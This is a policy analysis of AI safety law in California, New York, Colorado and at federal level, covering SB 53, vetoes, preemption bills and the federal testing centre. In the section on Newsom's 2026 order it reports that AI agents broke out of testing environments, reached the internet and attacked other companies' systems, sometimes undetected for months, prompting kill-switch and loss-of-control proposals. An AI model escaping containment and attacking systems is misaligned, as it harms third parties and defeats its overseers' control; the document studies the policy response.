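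SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to quietly depart from its framework, but the company still writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes and explains the change. It could therefore lower its standard and then comply with the lower one.

SB 53 did little to address Newsom's main objection. It still identifies dangerous models by computing power, adds a test of the company's revenue, and leaves out the smaller, specialised models he had warned about. Its requirements also don't depend on whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The bigger difference between SB 53 and SB 1047 is how much they require of the largest companies. The argument that the veto improved the law should therefore rest on the claim that SB 1047 required too much, which was only part of Newsom's explanation.

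The experts supported at least one of the dropped clauses. According to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, their final report called for third-party evaluations, with legal protection for the researchers who carry them out. SB 53 has no such requirement.

Legislators dropped other parts during bargaining. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a version that protected contractors as well as employees and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. A September analysis by the same committee (2025) noted changes made to address opponents' concerns, and its summary mentioned only employees. Newsom had asked for rules that could keep pace with the technology, but under the final law state officials can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to enact.

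### The 2026 order and recommendations

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described growing public alarm and calls from industry leaders for slower development. That September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

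On 18 September he went further with an executive order. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave two state agencies until 16 November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers
- having independent organisations verify the safety documents that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
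- adding loss-of-control incidents to the events that companies must report

Newsom's veto was enough to stop a shutdown requirement that the legislature passed in 2024. In 2026 he could not impose a similar requirement without the legislature, so he ordered his own agencies to study one.

The order also set deadlines in May and December 2027 for carrying out SB 813 and AB 1405. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could cancel the order. That would remove the deadlines but leave both statutes in force, so cancelling this part of the order would undo less than cancelling one with no statute behind it.

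The recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 1047 would have required companies to have a shutdown capability, but the new proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to act.

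Some of the details are stricter than those in the vetoed bill. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047 and 15 days under current law. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) also lists whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, state licences for auditors, and a suggestion that officials assign auditors to companies. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that hire them. Auditors would probably have felt the same pressure under SB 1047, because developers would have hired their own.

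The report also proposes a standby power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The campaign group AI Special Session, which quotes the report as advising against an immediate cap, argues that it may be too late to impose one by the time the danger is clear.

That group and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature before leaving office. Laws from a special session can take effect sooner than ordinary ones. A governor can call the session alone but cannot make legislators pass anything. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Legislative leaders had not publicly committed themselves.

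By 1 December, Newsom was planning to issue another executive order the following week. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported that it would let agencies begin administrative work on AI bills before the legislature had passed them. Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name the lawmakers, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

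The new legislature meets on 7 December, and the decision about a special session will probably fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. He has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", which is roughly what SB 53 lets them do. His pledge makes a second veto of these ideas unlikely, but he has not yet seen a final bill.

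California voters can also bypass the governor by passing a law through a ballot initiative. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's nonpartisan adviser, reviewed a proposed initiative to create an independent AI safety commission with authority over frontier companies. Initiative campaigns are slow and expensive, so they are a poor way to correct a veto quickly.

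### Did the veto delay protection or improve the law?

How long the veto delayed stronger protection in California depends on the clause, though one reading puts the delay at two years. SB 1047's planning duties would have applied from January 2025, and similar duties began under SB 53 a year later, in January 2026. The shutdown requirement was still not law in early December 2026, 26 months after the veto. Under the test from the first section, another body partly corrected Newsom's choice, through a bill that he had to sign. Nobody restored the shutdown duty or the yearly audits before the incidents of 2026, so the arrangement failed on those clauses, whether or not the veto was wise.

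It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the incidents. Newsom's September order mentions agents that hacked other companies and sometimes went undetected for months. A shutdown switch would have been little use until someone noticed what the agents were doing. Yearly audits might have exposed weak monitoring earlier, but the first would not have happened until 2026, and the companies would have chosen the auditors.

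The veto can also be read as removing a flawed bill and making room for a law that could last. The Assembly committee passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 to 0, and by 2026 the state was adding to the law instead of defending it. An early, mild statute may have made later ones easier to pass by giving officials some experience and companies time to adjust. The 2026 proposals also address problems that SB 1047 left open, such as who chooses the auditor.

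But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show that it will last. SB 1047 would also have been hard to repeal, since it too would have been a statute. The greater threats to either law are court challenges and federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A stricter law might plausibly have faced more of both, but this can't be tested because SB 1047 never took effect.

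The most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings would be detailed investigations of the 2026 incidents, including any findings from the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. If they show that a company could not shut its agents down promptly, or lacked controls that an auditor would have checked, the delay did real harm. If the companies could shut their agents down and had respectable safety plans but still missed the attacks, SB 1047 would probably have made little difference.

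Evidence about the bill's costs matters as much. Opponents predicted that developers would withhold open models and move their work elsewhere. The case for the veto is stronger if companies facing similar duties in other places have done so. Serious harm from a small, specialised model would also support Newsom's warning, but it would count against SB 53 too.

The governor's papers from 2024 could show whether a milder bill could have become law that year. If Newsom would have signed something like SB 53 that September, California could have had the milder law a year earlier. But if Wiener would have refused to narrow the bill, or Newsom would have rejected any broad safety law before the experts reported, the veto was closer to a necessary step toward it.

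The legislature's actions in 2027 will be weaker evidence about SB 1047 than they may seem, because the incidents have changed what voters, companies and the governor want. If it passes a shutdown requirement by a wide margin, supporters of SB 1047 will say they were right all along, but a rule that is popular after an accident may not have been workable before it.

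## Do many state governments make AI safety rules harder to stop?

Newsom's 2024 veto applied only in California. Legislators in other states could still pass the clauses he had rejected, and New York's legislature soon passed one of them. Sponsors of a rule therefore have many chances to enact it, but governors in different states may object to the same clauses, and Congress can override all the states' rules at once.

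Some state AI laws address discrimination and consumer harm, and mostly govern how businesses use AI on people, for example to screen job applicants. Others address catastrophic risk, and govern how a few large developers build and test their most capable models. California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on catastrophic risk by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The best-known setbacks in Virginia and Colorado involved discrimination laws, so they are only indirect evidence about rules for frontier models.

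### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, nine months after the veto of California's SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the two bills had the same maximum penalties.

The governor of New York cannot rewrite a bill, but she can bargain over one that has already passed. The legislature usually finishes its main business in June and sends bills to the governor over the rest of the year. Her time limit for signing a bill starts only when she receives it, so her staff may have months to tell the sponsors what she would veto. If the two sides agree on changes, she signs the original text and the legislature passes the changes early the next year in a separate bill, called a chapter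 amendment. Legislators have no legal duty to pass it, but they have a reason to, because they will need the governor's signature on other bills.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on these terms in December 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed amendment in early 2026.

| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
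| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Included | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

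Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, yet the sponsors accepted a much weaker text. A governor who can negotiate changes to a bill has more influence than one who can only sign or veto it.

Two legislatures therefore passed the ban on risky releases, but neither governor accepted it. Newsom and Hochul are both Democrats, and the same large companies lobbied in both states, so their decisions were probably not independent in the way the earlier arithmetic assumed. The California veto may also have affected what legislators elsewhere proposed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states had shifted their attention from liability to transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. The three bills it considered most significant, in California, New York and Michigan, would all have required large developers to publish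 safety protocols.

New York's law will add to California's by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and by creating an office dedicated to regulating them.

### Vetoes in New York and Virginia

Hochul vetoed another AI bill outright on 20 November 2026. It would have required generative AI platforms to display a clear notice that their output may be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Meta's AI had invented sexual harassment allegations about several state lawmakers, including the bill's two sponsors. Hochul objected that the bill also covered artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied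 against it with similar constitutional arguments.

Hochul's veto stopped the bill but probably did little harm. ChatGPT already displays a warning of this kind, though Grok, the chatbot on X, has one only in its terms of service. Clyde Vanel, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes to reach a compromise with Hochul in 2027.

Hochul has also acted against the industry's wishes without the legislature. Campbell reported that she had imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centres. She has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto a stricter moratorium that legislators passed.

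Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed House Bill 2094 in March 2025. The bill would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. Youngkin argued that the bill would be especially hard on small firms and that existing laws already protected consumers. It had passed narrowly, so its supporters could not realistically override him and, unlike New York's legislators, lost the whole bill.

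### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado had enacted a similar law in May 2024. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 regular session. That August, Polis signed a bill that delayed the act's enforcement from 1 February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported.

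Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case later that month, and a federal court paused enforcement, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026). The legislature then passed a replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) noted.

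Colorado's new law still covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its requirements as covering transparency, documentation and consumer rights. They are due to begin on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays them. The law drops the earlier duties to assess a system's impact and run a risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. It also limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or contracted for.

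Repealing the original act required joint consent, but this gave the act little protection because the people who had to consent had come to want a change. The governor had doubts from the start, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported broad bipartisan support for the replacement. The long delay before the act took effect probably also made repeal easier, since no consumer had yet benefited from the act.

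It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, because legislators had been trying to revise the act since 2024 and might have replaced it anyway. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) interpreted xAI's suit as a sign of concern that those efforts would not succeed before the deadline. The suit may have affected the timing of the replacement more than its content.

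### How many AI bills become law

Most state AI bills attract far less attention than these. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 of them in 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted that year. The two counts may not cover the same bills, but together they suggest roughly one in ten became law. Many of those measures did something minor, such as setting up a study group.

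Most of the other bills probably failed in the legislature, because a governor receives only bills that have passed it. A veto rate would have to be based on the number of AI bills that reached governors, not the number introduced.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed to gain support, while modest ones close to industry practice had become law. Having fifty legislatures therefore helps sponsors of a mild transparency rule more than sponsors of a ban on risky releases.

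### The moratorium and the president's order

If Congress has power over a subject, it can bar states from regulating that subject at all. In the earlier example, at least one of three separate state rules had a 42% chance of surviving four terms. If there is also a 50% chance that Congress displaces all three, that chance falls to 21%, and adding more states could never raise it above 50%. A federal law may replace the state rules with something equally good or better.

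The states' main protection is that Congress finds it hard to agree. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban, after opposition from state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators. Quinlan reported that House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defence bill and with President Trump's support. The final defence act did not include the ban.

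Trump issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which the Attorney General set up on 9 January in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March.

The president could start the process of blocking a state AI law on his own, but he could not complete it. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Commerce must refer the law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Until then, companies have to obey the state law.

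Colorado's act was the only state law that the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex. Proskauer said this appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado replaced the act within weeks, so the case is a poor test of whether the argument would succeed against other laws.

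Companies can also sue without federal help. In July 2026, xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology*, 2026). Neither case concerns a law on catastrophic risk.

### Federal bills on catastrophic risk

Bills in Congress are a more direct threat to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. It would also have written CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, into law.

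Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI had proposed much the same approach two days earlier under the name "reverse federalism". Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law.

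Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption and strengthening the federal powers somewhat.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsors narrowed before introducing it on 23 July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general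 laws. Colorado's new law would probably survive mostly intact, while the three safety laws would lose their central requirements.

California's plans for 2027 might survive only in part. The ban would cover a state requirement for independent verification, but a state power to order an emergency shutdown does not clearly belong to any of the ban's three areas, so a court would have to decide whether the ban covers it.

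The July bill also omits the June draft's three-year limit on the ban. Under that limit, the states would have regained their authority after three years unless both chambers of Congress agreed to renew the ban. Under the July bill, they would regain it only if both chambers agreed to repeal the ban, so either chamber could keep the ban in place by doing nothing.

In return, the July bill would impose stricter duties than SB 53 does. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and federal regulations would set minimum requirements for their safety frameworks. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The bill would also cover companies with modest revenue that spend heavily on AI, which SB 53's revenue test can miss.

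Much would depend on a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements and could raise the size thresholds, which would exempt some developers, but could not lower those thresholds. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal duties independently, so a federal attorney general who lost interest could not stop enforcement alone.

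In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a separate bill that would override state laws, create a duty of care for developers and let the government block unsafe models. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

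Two House plans followed on 19 November. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the other plan. Both are meant to preserve stronger state laws, but how much they protect will depend on the bills' wording.

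| Federal effort | Effect on state AI rules | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year ban | Senate removed it, 99–1, in July 2025 |
| Defence bill proposal, November 2025 | Ban on enforcement | Left out of the final act |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits against selected laws | Issued; Justice Department joined the Colorado case in April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on rules for developing models | Sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
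| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ban on rules in three areas, with no expiry date | In House committees in September; revised version announced in November |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Would override state laws | No text published by mid-September |
| House plans, November 2026 | Intended to keep stronger state laws | Summary and outline released |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

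### One national rule or many state rules

Supporters of a single rule argue that a patchwork of state rules costs companies money without making anyone safer. The Attorney General's memo quotes Trump's claim that fifty regimes make compliance especially hard for start-ups. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents a uniform standard as a way to prevent conflicting state regulation. A developer that must prepare different reports for several states may also have fewer staff for safety work.

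The argument about start-ups is stronger against discrimination laws, which can apply to ordinary employers and small software firms, than against safety laws whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. State laws can also differ without conflicting. A developer can meet both New York's and California's reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. Two laws would conflict if one forbade something the other required, such as publishing a particular test result.

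The strongest reason for a national rule is that one state's choices affect people in other states. If a developer changes a model for everyone because of one state's law, people elsewhere must live with a decision by officials they didn't elect. With fifty legislatures, at least one is likely to pass a bad rule, and a large state's mistake could affect the whole country. A dangerous model can also harm people outside its developer's home state. Congress represents everyone affected, and federal agencies have access to intelligence about weapons and foreign attackers that states usually lack.

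An article in Lawfare adds that states may call their AI laws experiments without testing a clear hypothesis or setting an end date. It argues that laws are hard to repeal, but Colorado's legislators repealed the state's act before it took effect. The argument also applies to an open-ended federal ban on state rules, because removing the ban would require joint consent.

Those who want to keep state authority reply that states can act when the federal government does not. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards that states could exceed. Hung (2026), in a law journal article on the failed moratorium, favours cooperation between federal and state governments over preventing states from regulating. Three states enacted safety laws while Congress was still debating drafts, which supports part of this reply.

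If a federal law preempts state AI safety rules, those rules can't serve as a backup when the federal law is weak or a later administration stops enforcing it. That loss matters less if Congress passes a strong law that officials enforce. Letting states exceed a federal minimum would keep the backup, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Sponsors of a national law therefore have to decide how much uniformity to give up.

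### Whether California's rule covers most developers

A law on catastrophic risk in one large state may be enough to reach most leading American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. Anyone can read a safety framework published under SB 53, wherever they live, and a company that trains one model for the whole country has little reason to test it less carefully for customers in Texas. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, therefore expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

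State rules on discrimination and chatbot warnings are less likely to change what companies do in other states. An employer can follow one hiring procedure in Colorado and another in Kansas, and a chatbot company could show an accuracy warning only to users in New York. A state attorney general may also struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the United States.

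If California's SB 53 already covers most major American developers, similar laws in New York and Illinois mainly serve as backups. They would keep companies under some legal duty if California weakened SB 53 or a state court struck it down. Stricter clauses, such as New York's 72-hour deadline, add requirements even while SB 53 is in force. But California's decisions matter much more than those of most other states, so one governor's veto there can affect models used throughout the country.

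## What happens to federal safety work that rests on a president's order?

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so federal safety work since 2023 has depended mostly on presidential orders and decisions by the Secretary of Commerce. Executive Order 14110, the most ambitious of those orders, was revoked after just under 15 months. Parts of it survived, mainly because agencies had already finished them or taken them over.

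### What Executive Order 14110 required

The strictest part of President Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to make AI developers report to the government. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), any company training such a model, or planning to, had to report:

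- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights, and how they were guarding them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

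The duty began at 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure California later used, or at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster of that speed could train a 10²⁶-operation model in about 12 days, so officials would have learned from these reports who could build a covered model at short notice. The Secretary of Commerce could update all the thresholds without Congress, whereas California officials cannot update SB 53's threshold on their own.

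Under this part of the order, a company that found that its model could help make a biological weapon had to tell the government but could still release the model. The order did not require a model to pass any test, and this part of it gave nobody the power to block a release.

A president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. For the developers' reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct parts of industry for national defence and collect information from companies. He used the president's emergency economic powers for separate reports on foreign customers who train large models on American cloud services. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised the use of a Cold War defence law for AI testing and reporting. No court ruled on that objection before the order was revoked.

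These old statutes allowed Biden to act without Congress, but they did not oblige any later president to use them in the same way.

### The revocation and what outlived it

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and does not mention AI.

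Three days later, the Trump administration gave a reason in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which described certain existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal of American "global AI dominance", as far as the law allowed. If an agency could not change a rule immediately, it had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

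The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days. Trump later cited the order as a basis for his December 2025 order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Part of Biden's order | Position in January 2025 | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs, weights and safety tests | Commerce had proposed a detailed rule but not finished it | Duty lost its basis on 20 January | Ended at once |
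| Reports on large computing clusters | Part of the same unfinished rule | Duty lost its basis the same day | Ended at once |
| Reports on foreign customers of cloud services | Proposed rule, unfinished | Instruction to write the rule lapsed | Ended at once |
| NIST guidelines for generative AI | Published in July 2024 | Companies can still follow them | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| NIST's work on testing advanced models | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Commerce renegotiated them and added three companies | Survived by agreement |
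| Study of AI and biological risks | National Academies working under contract | Published in March 2025 | Survived by contract |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Framework issued in 2024 | Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025 | Replacement ordered |
| Rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Two memos from the White House budget office | Budget office issued new memos in April 2025 | Replaced |
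| Policy on military and intelligence uses | Biden memorandum of October 2024 | Trump memorandum of June 2026 | Replaced |

Most of the order's safety tasks had deadlines of 270 days or less, so they were due by late July 2024. Revoking the order could still end its continuing duties, including its most important safety duty, though it could not undo studies already published.

The reporting duty might have lasted longer if Commerce had finished its rule. An agency normally has to consult the public and give reasons before it repeals a final rule, and opponents can challenge the repeal in court. Even then, the instruction to grant exemptions could have left the rule with little or no effect during the repeal process.

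The revocation left the underlying legal powers in place. Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter to Congress that the national emergency behind the cloud provisions remained in effect. The Defense Production Act was also still law. Another president could therefore restore much of Biden's order as easily as Trump cancelled it.

This arrangement failed the test from the first section in the case of the compulsory federal reports, because Trump's choice decided the outcome and Congress did not reverse it. California's SB 53 partly filled the gap from January 2026, but the reports it requires go to the state rather than the federal government.

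### The June 2026 order

Trump himself brought back a form of federal review more than 16 months after the revocation. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, asking developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

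Unlike Biden's reporting duty, this review is voluntary. It is also narrower, because officials choose models based on their cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. But the government could learn more in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself, whereas Biden's order mostly gave them the companies' own test results. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

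The testing process is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. One official can therefore keep a finding from the people best placed to act on it. The same control could stop attackers from learning about a weakness before anyone has fixed it.

### A testing centre without a statute

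The Commerce Department set up the government's AI testing centre, the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST in November 2023. The institute took on much of the technical work in Biden's order, but the department had created it under its own general authority rather than the order, so revoking the order did not abolish it. No statute listed the institute's tasks, so the next Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, was free to change them.

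Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, described the change as more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved from safety to standards and innovation. The centre also studied Chinese models and published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's.

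Testing of American models continued. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still running and had been renegotiated to match the Secretary's directives and Trump's action plan. The agreements gave the testing some continuity that the order could not, though they lasted partly because both sides still wanted them.

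The centre's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026) reports in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason, so the resignation is weak evidence of political interference.

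Officials also told the centre to pause publication of its reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised. The reports had still not resumed in early November.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the pause. In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he argued that public findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". Secrecy is easier to defend for a report that describes a working method of attack than for a general comparison of models.

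The Congressional Research Service noted that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The centre published its reports as a matter of practice, so one instruction was enough to stop them.

### Closer to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

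Its reporting line was changing too. Three of the centre's senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story from the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had himself invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

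In November the Associated Press reported something similar in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

The evidence for the new reporting line therefore comes largely from unnamed sources, although the two accounts support each other. The absence of a permanent director and the halt to public reports are better established. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute test results to please the technology industry, but the Associated Press gave no example of this.

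The centre had little formal independence before the move. The president could already give instructions to the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, and NIST's director oversees the centre. But the move may remove the chance for Commerce officials to object to an instruction before it reaches the testers.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right while the results stay secret. If the centre published its results again, outsiders could compare them with its British counterpart's findings on the same models. Consistently milder American findings would support the critics, though differences in testing methods might also explain them.

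### Comparison with the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer reported that the UK institute's budget was almost six times the American centre's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counted half of a $10 million government loan, which the centre is spending over two years, as part of the centre's annual budget. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

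| | US testing centre | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | November 2023, in the Commerce Department | November 2023, in the science and technology ministry |
| Founding statute | None | None |
| Power to regulate companies | None | No direct power |
| Annual funding | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
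| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Interim director appointed in September 2025 |

The two bodies have much the same legal basis, so that cannot explain why one has been steadier. The UK institute carried on after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. But both British parties wanted the institute, so the change of government was a much easier test than the one in Washington.

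Transformer reported that documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. Differences in funding and staff are one likely explanation. Another is that the American centre passed on its findings privately, so the documents are an imperfect measure of its work.

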